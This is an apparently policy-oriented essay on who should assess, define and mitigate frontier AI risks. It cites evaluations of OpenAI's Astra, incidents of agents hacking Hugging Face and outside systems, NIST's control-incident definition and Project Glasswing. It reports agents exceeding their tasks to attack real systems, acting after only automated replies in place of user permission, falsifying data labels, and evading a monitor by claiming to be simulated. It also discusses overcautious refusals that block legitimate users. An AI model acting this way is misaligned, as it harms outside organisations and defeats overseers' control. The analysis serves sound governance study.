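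Comparing the two sets of instructions also helps developers choose safeguards. Clearer instructions cut the rate of attempted attacks from about one run in eight to one in 250. If that lower rate held in practice, 10,000 similar tasks would still produce about 40 attempted attacks, so a developer could not rely on instructions alone. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%).

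UK AISI could not tell how far these results apply outside a simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But other developers' models had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated, so Astra's remarks are not very reassuring. The institute was running further experiments on this, and warned that its tests covered only a narrow range of behaviour.

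### What specialists know about each hazard

OpenAI relies on outside specialists for much of its biological testing. One of its tests uses 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. When SecureBio gave its questions to 36 virologists, they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set a warning threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.8%.

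For the more serious Critical level, OpenAI introduced three tests based on unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists. It used a survey of 14 external experts to help set the threshold scores. Astra did not reach any of them, but OpenAI says these thresholds are preliminary and difficult to set. In these cases, the company had the model but needed outside data to test it and outside judgement to decide which scores should cause concern.

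Specialists may in turn need the developer's help to understand a score. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, on which the experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time. Astra scored 63.3%, well below the experts, but OpenAI had trained it to refuse some dangerous questions. Counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit of 90%, which is above the experts' score.

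A model that answers such questions well may still be of little help to a beginner in the laboratory. Researchers led by Active Site tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks represented stages of work with viruses. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

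The models available at the time already did well on biology benchmarks, so anyone relying on the scores alone would have expected a larger effect. AI may still have helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that it was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both a small disadvantage and a large benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its results don't establish what a novice could do with Astra. OpenAI treats Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution and acknowledges that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

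Cyber-security specialists can get results faster because they can test a model on software without recruiting beginners or waiting for cells to grow. The security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used testing by Irregular in its assessment of Astra.

### Defences and the people who depend on them

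During OpenAI's tests, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI then began reporting them to the software's maintainers. From that point, much of the relevant knowledge lies outside the company. The maintainers know how hard the flaws will be to fix, and each organisation using the software knows whether it can install the fixes without interrupting its work.

Suppose Ferret finds a flaw in a program that 200 hospitals use, and Ferret's developer gives defenders the planned eight weeks. At 150 hospitals, technicians can install the repair in a few days. The other 50 run the program on medical equipment that the supplier must check first, which takes five months. Those 50 would still be exposed when Ferret became public. The developer could learn this by asking, although a hospital might hesitate to give an outside company a list of its unrepaired machines.

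Some weak points become known only after an attack. In Anthropic's most serious incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. More thorough testing beforehand could have revealed that the model would attack, but not which organisations would install the package.

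No laboratory test can measure what people value, so learning this takes another kind of inquiry. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when an account appears to be high risk. This may stop an attacker, but it may also stop a hospital technician whose account the company flagged by mistake. OpenAI can count both outcomes, but how many wrongly refused technicians would be too many depends on how people weigh the lost help against the attacks prevented.

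Developers learn about some of these preferences from their customers. But a patient whose operation is cancelled after an attack may never have used the model involved, and so would not appear in the developer's customer surveys. Public consultations and elected representatives can reach more of the people affected, though they will often disagree with one another.

Government officials can overlook these concerns too. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, argued that the US administration's emphasis on national security favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026).

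### How much outsiders can see and afford

The strongest evidence against relying on outsiders is that they often get little time and access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but did not regard this as substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because the time was so short and Astra's output often mentioned that it was being tested.

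OpenAI also limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, asking METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began after the sighting in May, the alert in June and the crash in early July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had noted that METR's review would answer a set list of questions rather than look for root causes. The groups' 91-page analysis therefore could not fully explain why OpenAI's staff had missed the earlier signs.

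Anthropic promised METR broader access for its own investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR must both agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. Both companies have also promised to let some evaluators work inside their offices, but they can limit evaluators' access or end the arrangement.

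Government testers vary widely in their resources. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director had lasted only days in April, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the centre had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, and former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

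The US government knows more about cyber-attacks than CAISI's budget suggests, because the National Security Agency has far more experience of them. But that knowledge is mostly secret, and it doesn't help much with biology or with what patients want. Many governments have no equivalent of either body. The UN panel found in a July report, covered in eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, that most countries cannot evaluate frontier models themselves and that safety assurances still depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

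Outsiders with more money and access could still make mistakes. Between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in UK AISI's cyber-security tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet. An extract from the institute's technical report, published by the software developer Simon Willison, lists 19 instances across 122 attempts at two challenges. Some of these instances targeted real people and organisations. Those efforts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. UK AISI concluded that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner, as Dunton reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

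More funding and access for outside testers could correct some of these weaknesses, since developers set the three-day and one-week limits and governments set the testers' budgets. But giving outsiders authority before that happens could make decisions worse, because someone who has tested a model for only three days may block a safe release or approve a dangerous one.

### Could hiring or AI researchers close the gaps?

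A developer could hire virologists, security experts and people who have run hospital networks. This would probably help most with specialist knowledge of hazards, much of which OpenAI already gets from partners. The new employees would also bring some knowledge of defences, but it would go out of date as hospitals changed their systems. Any former intelligence officers among them could not freely share classified information.

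Hiring experts does not ensure that the company will act on what they know. OpenAI employees noticed the agents' message board in May, but their observations did not reach the right people in time. The employer also decides which specialists to keep and how to organise them, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Preparedness team.

AI systems could help with the volume of material. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic. A person who spent one minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years. A company could not plausibly hire enough people to read all its records closely, so some automated review is probably unavoidable.

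The same investigation shows why such reviews need checking. An AI agent carried out Anthropic's first search, which missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic also found that one type of AI monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. If a developer uses closely related models to do the work and to review it, both may make the same mistake.

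Tests of AI systems as safety researchers have had mixed results. UK AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, and very few refusals to help. In Apollo's simulated research task, however, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. Apollo's doubts about its short test apply to these results too.

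Even a reliable AI researcher would need access to the relevant facts. It could search a developer's transcripts in days and perhaps design better biology experiments, but someone would still have to run them in a laboratory. It could know which hospitals had left a flaw unrepaired only if the hospitals, or someone they trusted, told it.

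## Who should define the safety problem?

Defining the safety problem takes value judgements as well as evidence, so even complete knowledge of a model, its hazards and the defences against them would not be enough to define it. The definition also determines much of what happens later.

### From harms to thresholds

The psychologist Paul Slovic used American coal mining to show how a measure can contain a value judgement. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. A government interested in how many lives are lost producing the country's coal might prefer deaths per ton, while a miner deciding whether to take a job would want deaths per miner. Both figures were accurate, and better statistics could not show which was the right measure of safety.

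The same problem arises with Ferret. Suppose analysts expect that, without safeguards, it would contribute to four ransom attacks on hospitals in its first year, costing $20 million each, and 3,000 attacks on small firms, costing $50,000 each. If the definition covers only vital services, the expected damage is $80 million, and a head start for the hospitals' software suppliers might prevent most of it. If the definition also covers small firms, the same evidence adds $150 million to the expected damage. A head start would help small firms less, because many have nobody to install repairs quickly. The case for restricting public access therefore becomes much stronger.

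Setting a threshold requires another judgement. Developers often start with a scenario of serious harm, work out which skills an attacker would lack, and look for a test score suggesting that the model can supply them. They may also use human performance as a guide, as OpenAI did when it set its virology warning level near the score of an 80th-percentile expert. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding a safety margin to allow for uncertainty.

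Ferret's threshold of 30 could have come from such a margin. Perhaps the testers believe serious danger begins at a score of about 40, but their test may understate a model's ability by up to ten points because users will find better ways to prompt it. A threshold of 30 will give some harmless models protection they don't need, which delays useful tools for hospitals, but raising it to 40 will let some dangerous models pass. Further research might reduce the uncertainty from ten points to four, but it can't determine how many needless delays are worth accepting to catch one more dangerous model.

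### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published a definition that depends heavily on the word "uninstructed". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote it through its testing centre, CAISSI, with the NSA and CISA. The definition is part of a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that a recent executive order told federal agencies to use.

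An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but must be meant to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An analysis in the National Law Review explains that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It also excludes actions by a model that somebody deliberately trained with a hidden back door.

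Applied to Ferret, the definition gives these results.

| What happens | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers confine Ferret to a practice network, but it finds a gap and breaks into another company | Yes | Nobody told it to leave |
| Ferret finds the gap, but a monitor shuts it down before it gets out | Near-miss | There was an imminent risk of an incident |
| Ferret reads a web page with an attacker's hidden instructions and sends out a hospital's passwords | No | The attacker instructed it |
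| A gang asks Ferret to attack a hospital, and it does | No | The gang instructed it |
| Ferret writes a faulty repair, as requested, and a hospital's system crashes | Probably not | It made a mistake within its task |

Separating these cases makes sense because an agent that obeys a criminal has a different fault from one that ignores its operator, and engineers may need different remedies for each. American law already defines cyber-security incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The new definition covers cases in which the AI system causes the problem, including some outside computing, such as an unauthorised payment by an agent.

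The earlier definitions fitted such cases badly. SecurityWeek reported on a CISA exercise about AI incidents that jeopardised the AI system itself, other systems that it enabled or created, or the information on any of them. An agent breaking into an unrelated company would not obviously have counted as such an incident. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a NIST presentation from May 2026 (Nelson, 2026), still matched the working definition that NIST shared with CISA to AI's role as a victim or target.

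A count of control incidents can be misleading as a measure of overall safety. Suppose a group of hospitals records 20 leaks of patients' data by AI agents in a year. Five are uninstructed, which makes them control incidents, and 15 follow hidden instructions. The next year, a new model causes 3 uninstructed leaks and 27 that follow hidden instructions. Control incidents have fallen by 40%, but total leaks have risen by 50%. The hospitals might have to report the other leaks as ordinary cyber-security incidents, but someone looking only at control incidents would still conclude that the new model was safer.

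Classifying an incident can also be difficult. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. If one agent acts on another's note, the definition alone doesn't settle whether the note came from an "adversarial source". In Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions described their hacking exercises as simulated, so one could argue that the models were only following instructions. But the real systems lay outside the intended task, and the agencies count exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as a possible control incident. An investigator would need the instructions and transcripts to settle such a case. The developer holds these records, and the practices ask developers to preserve such evidence.

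The definition also reflects the concerns of the organisations that run the agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. The writer, whose company has a commercial interest in such problems, objects that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens that an agent uses to act inside a customer's systems.

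Members of a NIST task group on agent capabilities and containment gave feedback on the AI incident response practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST planned the group as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so a hospital or another potential victim had no obvious place in it. A NIST workshop in May had drawn a broader mix of more than 400 people, including some from civil society. They discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, among other subjects, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

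NIST may yet cover much of what this definition leaves out. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for guidance on cyber-security incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Separate guidance would let specialists handle each problem, but both documents could leave out incidents that have several causes. For example, an agent might follow an attacker's hidden instruction and then go much further than the attacker had asked.

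### Four sources of definitions

Most frontier developers still list the dangers and set the thresholds themselves, so they can use private knowledge of their models and revise both quickly. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many leading companies promised to set thresholds "with input from trusted actors", but each company could choose which actors to trust. Newman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's early-warning threshold for cyber-attacks in tests in early 2025, and that Google said a version released within months might reach the critical level. They welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

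The order in the Federal Register lets the government set the threshold, but only for cyber capabilities. Its classified benchmark measures what a model can do, not whether it will stay within its task. The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework weeks after rogue agents breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A test of hacking skill might identify models capable of such breaches without showing which ones were likely to attempt them.

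Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that secrecy can stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that outside researchers cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The order doesn't even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Even if officials ran the benchmark perfectly, they could still miss harms outside cyber-security that many people care about.

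The EU negotiated its list of systemic risks in public. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Independent experts drafted the code over about nine months, with contributions from roughly a thousand companies, researchers, civil-society groups and others. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but by the third draft the experts had moved it to a set of additional risks for developers to consider. Anyone who considered this a serious mistake could see the change and object before the experts finished, which they couldn't have done with a classified benchmark.

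The code defines only part of the safety problem centrally. Signatories must set measurable levels for each risk, but they choose the levels, so two companies can agree that cyber offence is a systemic risk and still set different thresholds for acting on it. They must also check whether their models might pose risks beyond the four named risks, such as risks to fundamental rights.

Industry groups can also write a shared taxonomy, an organised list of risks with common definitions. On 1 December 2026, the chip-maker NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the tools combine shared definitions with tests and targeted further training, so a developer can find a weakness, try to correct it and measure the result. NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the taxonomy,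 which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis uses in a public index that compares open-weight and proprietary models.

The index tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, so it could show that a protected version of Ferret was refusing to help hospital technicians. But a model's rank isn't enough to decide when to stop its release, because one model would rank first even if all of them were dangerous. NVIDIA and Microsoft also develop AI models, so neither is a neutral judge of what should count as a risk. Newman and colleagues had similarly objected to earlier industry initiatives because leading developers supplied nearly all of the initiatives' funding.

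| Source of the definition | Who chooses the harms | Who sets the level for action | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety framework | The developer | The developer | The published policy and whatever results the company releases |
| Classified US benchmark | The president's order limits it to cyber capabilities | Federal agencies, with the NSA director applying it to each model | The order, but not the test or threshold |
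| EU code of practice | Independent experts, after public negotiation | Each developer | The list and the drafts |
| Model Risk Bench | NVIDIA and Microsoft | Nobody, since it provides tests and scores | The tools, which are available online |

Newman and colleagues would involve government, academia and civil society in setting the thresholds as well as choosing the harms. Their proposals cover eight categories, including weapons and cyber-attacks but also discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. That wider scope makes agreement harder, because testers can count working attacks on software, but people disagree about what level of economic disruption would be intolerable.

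### The case for a wider group

Two reports by the US National Research Council, which advised the government on scientific questions, set out the classic argument about how experts and the public should share this work. Its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, responded to disputes over cancer-causing chemicals. The council wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk (estimating how dangerous a chemical was) and managing it (deciding what to do). It did not recommend putting the two tasks in separate organisations.

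The council divided assessment into four steps. Scientists identify a hazard, estimate how the harm varies with the dose, estimate how much of the substance people encounter, and combine these findings into a description of the risk. The council recognised that science alone can't settle some of the choices involved, such as how to infer the effect of a small dose on people from that of a large dose on mice. It wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that officials couldn't quietly change the method to get their preferred result.

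The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that involving the public only after experts had finished was often too late. An analysis could be technically excellent and still answer a question that didn't matter to the people facing the risk. The report recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation, with interested and affected people taking part from the start. They would help define the problem, experts would investigate it, and the results might lead everyone to reconsider the question. Responsible officials would still make the decision.

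For Ferret, hospital staff might explain that losing the appointment system for three days would harm more patients than the theft of old billing records. Security experts could then test how often Ferret disables such a system in a simulated hospital. If it almost never does so but often corrupts prescription records, the experts would tell the staff, who might put prescriptions at the top of the list. The experts would measure Ferret's success rates and decide with the staff which ones mattered.

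This division of work is harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. Unlike a chemical, an AI model can gain new abilities when someone gives it better tools. Toxicologists also had decades of experience with dose and response, while AI testers often disagree about what their scores mean. But if AI measurements contain more hidden judgements, it is more important for people outside the laboratory to know about them.

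### Asking the public about AI rules

Developers have asked the public about rules for their models, with some effect on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

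The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a set of written principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. They then trained one small model on each set of principles. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

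OpenAI ran a larger international exercise in 2025, which it described in *Collective Alignment*. Just over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to questions involving contested values and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two largely matched. Where they differed, the company drew up possible changes, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others.

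These exercises show that ordinary people can contribute usable rules and that their contributions can change a model or a policy. They are much weaker evidence that the public can set safety thresholds. Participants judged how a chatbot should answer people, which is more familiar than judging how much hacking skill is too much for a model to have. They also mostly voted or ranked answers individually, without the extended discussion that the 1996 report described. In both cases, the company chose the subject and kept control of the outcome.

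### Cost, delay, secrecy and representation

An online vote by 1,000 people is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Bringing people together for several days, paying them and giving them expert advice costs considerably more than a vote, and a small developer might struggle to do it for every model. The 1996 report recommended matching the effort to the importance of the decision. Developers could also share the cost, since they don't each need to ask the public separately whether attacks on small firms should count.

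Delay is a more serious objection. The EU's experts took about nine months to write the code, while Google had warned that its next model might reach a critical level within a few months. A group that began work only after seeing the test results would often finish too late. But people's views about which harms matter probably change more slowly than models. A broad group could revise the list once a year, and technical experts could update the tests in between. An unfamiliar hazard might still appear between revisions, so somebody would need the authority to add it temporarily.

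Some information has to stay secret because a detailed description of an attack could help someone carry it out, but people can still discuss the consequences. A panel can consider whether three days without hospital appointments is a serious harm without learning how to cause it. The definition can also be public while the test questions remain private. In July, NIST launched a testing programme that uses sequestered data, which is kept from the developers under evaluation, though outsiders still have to trust whoever holds it.

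The participants may not represent the people they are meant to speak for. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that activists, academics and professional consultants usually dominate participatory meetings, and that supporters of community governance have no good way to prevent an organised minority from taking control. Random selection would help, but it can miss the people most affected. If one adult in 2,000 maintains hospital computers, a random sample of 1,000 adults has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. Organisers could invite some separately, but would then have to decide which other groups deserved the same treatment.

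Cosmos Institute still favours distributing many decisions about how people use AI. It thinks oncologists, for instance, know things about AI in cancer medicine that a central regulator can't. But it counts setting thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities among the few tasks that states need to coordinate. On this view, hospital staff could help explain how an attack would affect them, but a national or international body would write the rule.

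### What a common definition gains and misses

Without a common definition, even precise scores can be misleading. Suppose Ferret has a 20% chance of producing a working attack on each independent attempt. If its developer counts only the first attempt, it will report a success rate of about 20%. If a rival with an equally capable model allows five attempts and counts any success, it will report about 67%, because the chance of failing all five times is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Only the rival's model would exceed a 30% threshold.

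A common test would remove that difference and make it harder for a company to choose the method that makes its model look safest. It would also help a regulator see whether danger was increasing across the industry. But every developer would then share the test's blind spots, and they might all focus on the harms it measured.

NIST's risk categories show how an unfamiliar hazard can go unnamed. In July 2024, NIST published guidance that sorted the risks of generative AI into twelve categories, including help with weapons, false answers and environmental damage. Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, explains that NIST focused mostly on risks for which evidence already existed. Several groups had asked it to include harm to jobs and workplaces, but it did not. None of the twelve titles refers to an agent that breaks out of its assigned task. Some of the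 categories could be stretched to include that problem, but two years later NIST and its partners needed a new term for it.

An evidence-based list of hazards will often be late, because people have to notice a hazard before they can collect evidence about it. Developers and regulators could reduce the delay by treating the common list as a minimum and making it easy to add to. The EU code partly does this by having signatories search for systemic risks beyond those it lists. The NIST practices recommend that organisations voluntarily report near-misses, which could reveal a new kind of failure before it causes serious harm.

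Much of the useful evidence will come from organisations that use AI agents or are harmed by them. A developer can see what its agent tried to do, but only the company whose systems the agent entered can see what happened there. The TechRadar article recommends that companies using agents publish their near-misses.

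## Who should choose the safeguards, the first users and the timing?

People who agree on what counts as dangerous can still disagree about how to reduce the danger. Two developers could both want to prevent attacks on hospitals, but one might train its model to refuse more requests while the other gives the hospitals' software suppliers early access. The main argument for letting many people make these choices is that good safeguards depend on practical details that no central body can gather in time. This argument comes from economics and research on shared resources, and it assumes conditions that frontier releases only partly meet.

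### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could not run an economy well because much of the knowledge it needed would never reach it. Besides scientific knowledge, people have what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper may know that a vessel is about to sail half empty and have only a few days to use that fact. A planning office that works from statistics would miss it, because compiling statistics means ignoring small differences between ships.

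Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. He also accepted that people could contribute their local knowledge by actively cooperating in a decision that someone else makes. A central body that worked closely with hospitals could therefore meet part of his objection.

For Ferret, the local knowledge includes which night a hospital can switch off its prescription system to install a repair, and which old scanner will stop working afterwards. If a ministry ordered every hospital to install all repairs within 14 days, some would have to choose between breaking the rule and closing a ward.

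The person on the spot also needs to know how a decision affects everyone else, and Hayek argued that prices provide this information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. AI safeguards have no equally good signal. When an equipment supplier takes five months to check a repair, its prices don't rise to reflect the attacks that occur in the meantime. Legal liability or insurance could make the supplier or the developer bear some of these costs, but only if investigators can trace an attack to its source. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems.

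### Ostrom's argument about different rules

*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) argues that people who share a resource, such as a fishery, pasture or irrigation water, can manage it without ruining it, even if neither the state nor private owners take control. In one part of Nepal, a government irrigation system built with modern engineering replaced five systems that farmers had run themselves. Its designers had not studied the farmers' rules for sharing water, and it never reliably supplied more than two of the villages that the old systems had served.

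Polycentric arrangements also leave some tasks to larger authorities. In Maine's lobster fishery, for example, the fishers of each harbour traditionally decided who could set traps in their waters, while state law protected egg-bearing lobsters along the whole coast.

Using different rules in different places can also be a kind of insurance. Ostrom and colleagues wrote that when groups experiment separately, each is as likely to make a mistake as before, but a disaster across the whole region becomes much less likely. Suppose five districts manage separate fisheries, and any rule has a 10% chance of destroying the stock. If all five use the same rule, they have a 10% chance of losing every fishery. If they choose different rules that fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but the other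 districts would still have fish and could learn from the failure.

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous frontier models and choose their own protections against theft, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is about 41%, and this may be the figure that matters, because a criminal gang needs only one of the models to attack hospitals anywhere. A common standard with the same 10% chance of failing would be safer in this respect, although its failure could expose all five models together. The case for varied protections is therefore weak when a single failure can cause most of the damage.

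### Feedback, comparable results and local harms

People can learn from different rules only if they see the results fairly soon, can compare them, and can survive the mistakes. Ostrom and colleagues found that users of a shared resource are more likely to organise successfully when they have reliable indicators of its condition and a common understanding of how their actions affect one another. Organising is harder when the resource is large and complex and its users have very different interests.

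Some choices about Ferret would provide quick feedback. Its developer could learn within days that a filter was refusing legitimate requests from hospital technicians, and a software maintainer would know when a repair was ready. Counting the attacks a safeguard has prevented is much harder, because a criminal who gives up may leave no record.

Comparing releases is also difficult. If Ferret's developer gives defenders eight weeks and four attacks follow, while a rival gives them sixteen weeks and two attacks follow, the longer period may not explain the difference. Criminals might prefer Ferret, or the rival might have sold its model to fewer people. Developers could make such comparisons more useful by reporting safeguards and incidents in the same format, but they would still learn slowly with only a few major releases a year.

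Some bad choices do limited harm. A hospital that repairs its systems in the wrong order mainly endangers its own patients, and a developer can correct an overcautious filter. But if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, neither the developer nor the hospital can contain the harm.

Polycentric governance can be applied to harms that cross borders. Ostrom favoured it for climate change, and *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* adds that competing authorities can learn from one another's experiments and make the whole system more resilient. But greenhouse gases come from many sources and build up over decades, which gives governments some time to compare policies, whereas a stolen model could do serious damage within weeks. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles to AI agents inside a single company. Conditions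 for polycentric governance may be better there, because the company can usually observe the agents' work and change the rules.

These conditions favour leaving repairs and many filter adjustments to the people closest to them. They give much less support for letting each developer decide how well to protect its weights. Choosing the first users falls between the two, because it takes detailed knowledge of who can fix what, but a single careless user could let the model escape.

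### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced that choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose programming skill also made it very good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people responsible for the software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's claim that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. UK AISI provided some independent support. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a mathematical study of release timing by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), reports AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-stage network break-in from start to finish.

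Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and tests, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first such document for a model without a commercial release. It then set up Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme for organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws.

The 11 outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which might otherwise have struggled to afford the work.

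In June, the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, sectors that were poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access.

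By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical in severity, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws. Mozilla's results are more informative because they include repairs. Landolt and colleagues relay Mozilla's report that it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how many of those flaws criminals would have found and exploited.

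### Anthropic's reasons and the objection to its role

Anthropic wanted to offer models of this strength more widely, but it first needed safeguards that would stop attackers without hindering defenders. As far as it knew, no developer had them yet. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without protection against misuse. Defenders therefore had limited time to prepare, whatever Anthropic did with its own model.

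These are good reasons to give some organisations early access, but they do not explain why Anthropic should choose which ones. Early access to such a model is a strategic advantage because it lets an organisation strengthen its own systems before others can, and perhaps find weaknesses in theirs. Anthropic distributed this advantage without publishing detailed criteria or having to answer to an outside body for its choices.

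The company described what its partners had in common, but in its two accounts of the programme it did not set out the security requirements, explain how it ranked candidates, or offer an appeal to those it rejected. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also offered Mythos Preview through their cloud services. All three maintain software that very many people use, so they may well have been chosen on merit. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether commercial ties influenced the selection.

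Choosing defenders can also become a foreign-policy decision. An American company may think first of the software its own customers use, while a citizen of a smaller country might think that country's cyber-security agency a better recipient. If the agency applied, Anthropic would have to decide whether to trust that country's government not to use the model against neighbours or political opponents. Employees of an AI company have no special knowledge of that question and no public mandate to answer it.

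The choice of partners reduced some of this unfairness. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries that had no partner in the programme. Starting with the maintainers of widely used software therefore protects people beyond the partner countries, but it does much less for a ministry whose tax system runs on software that nobody else uses.

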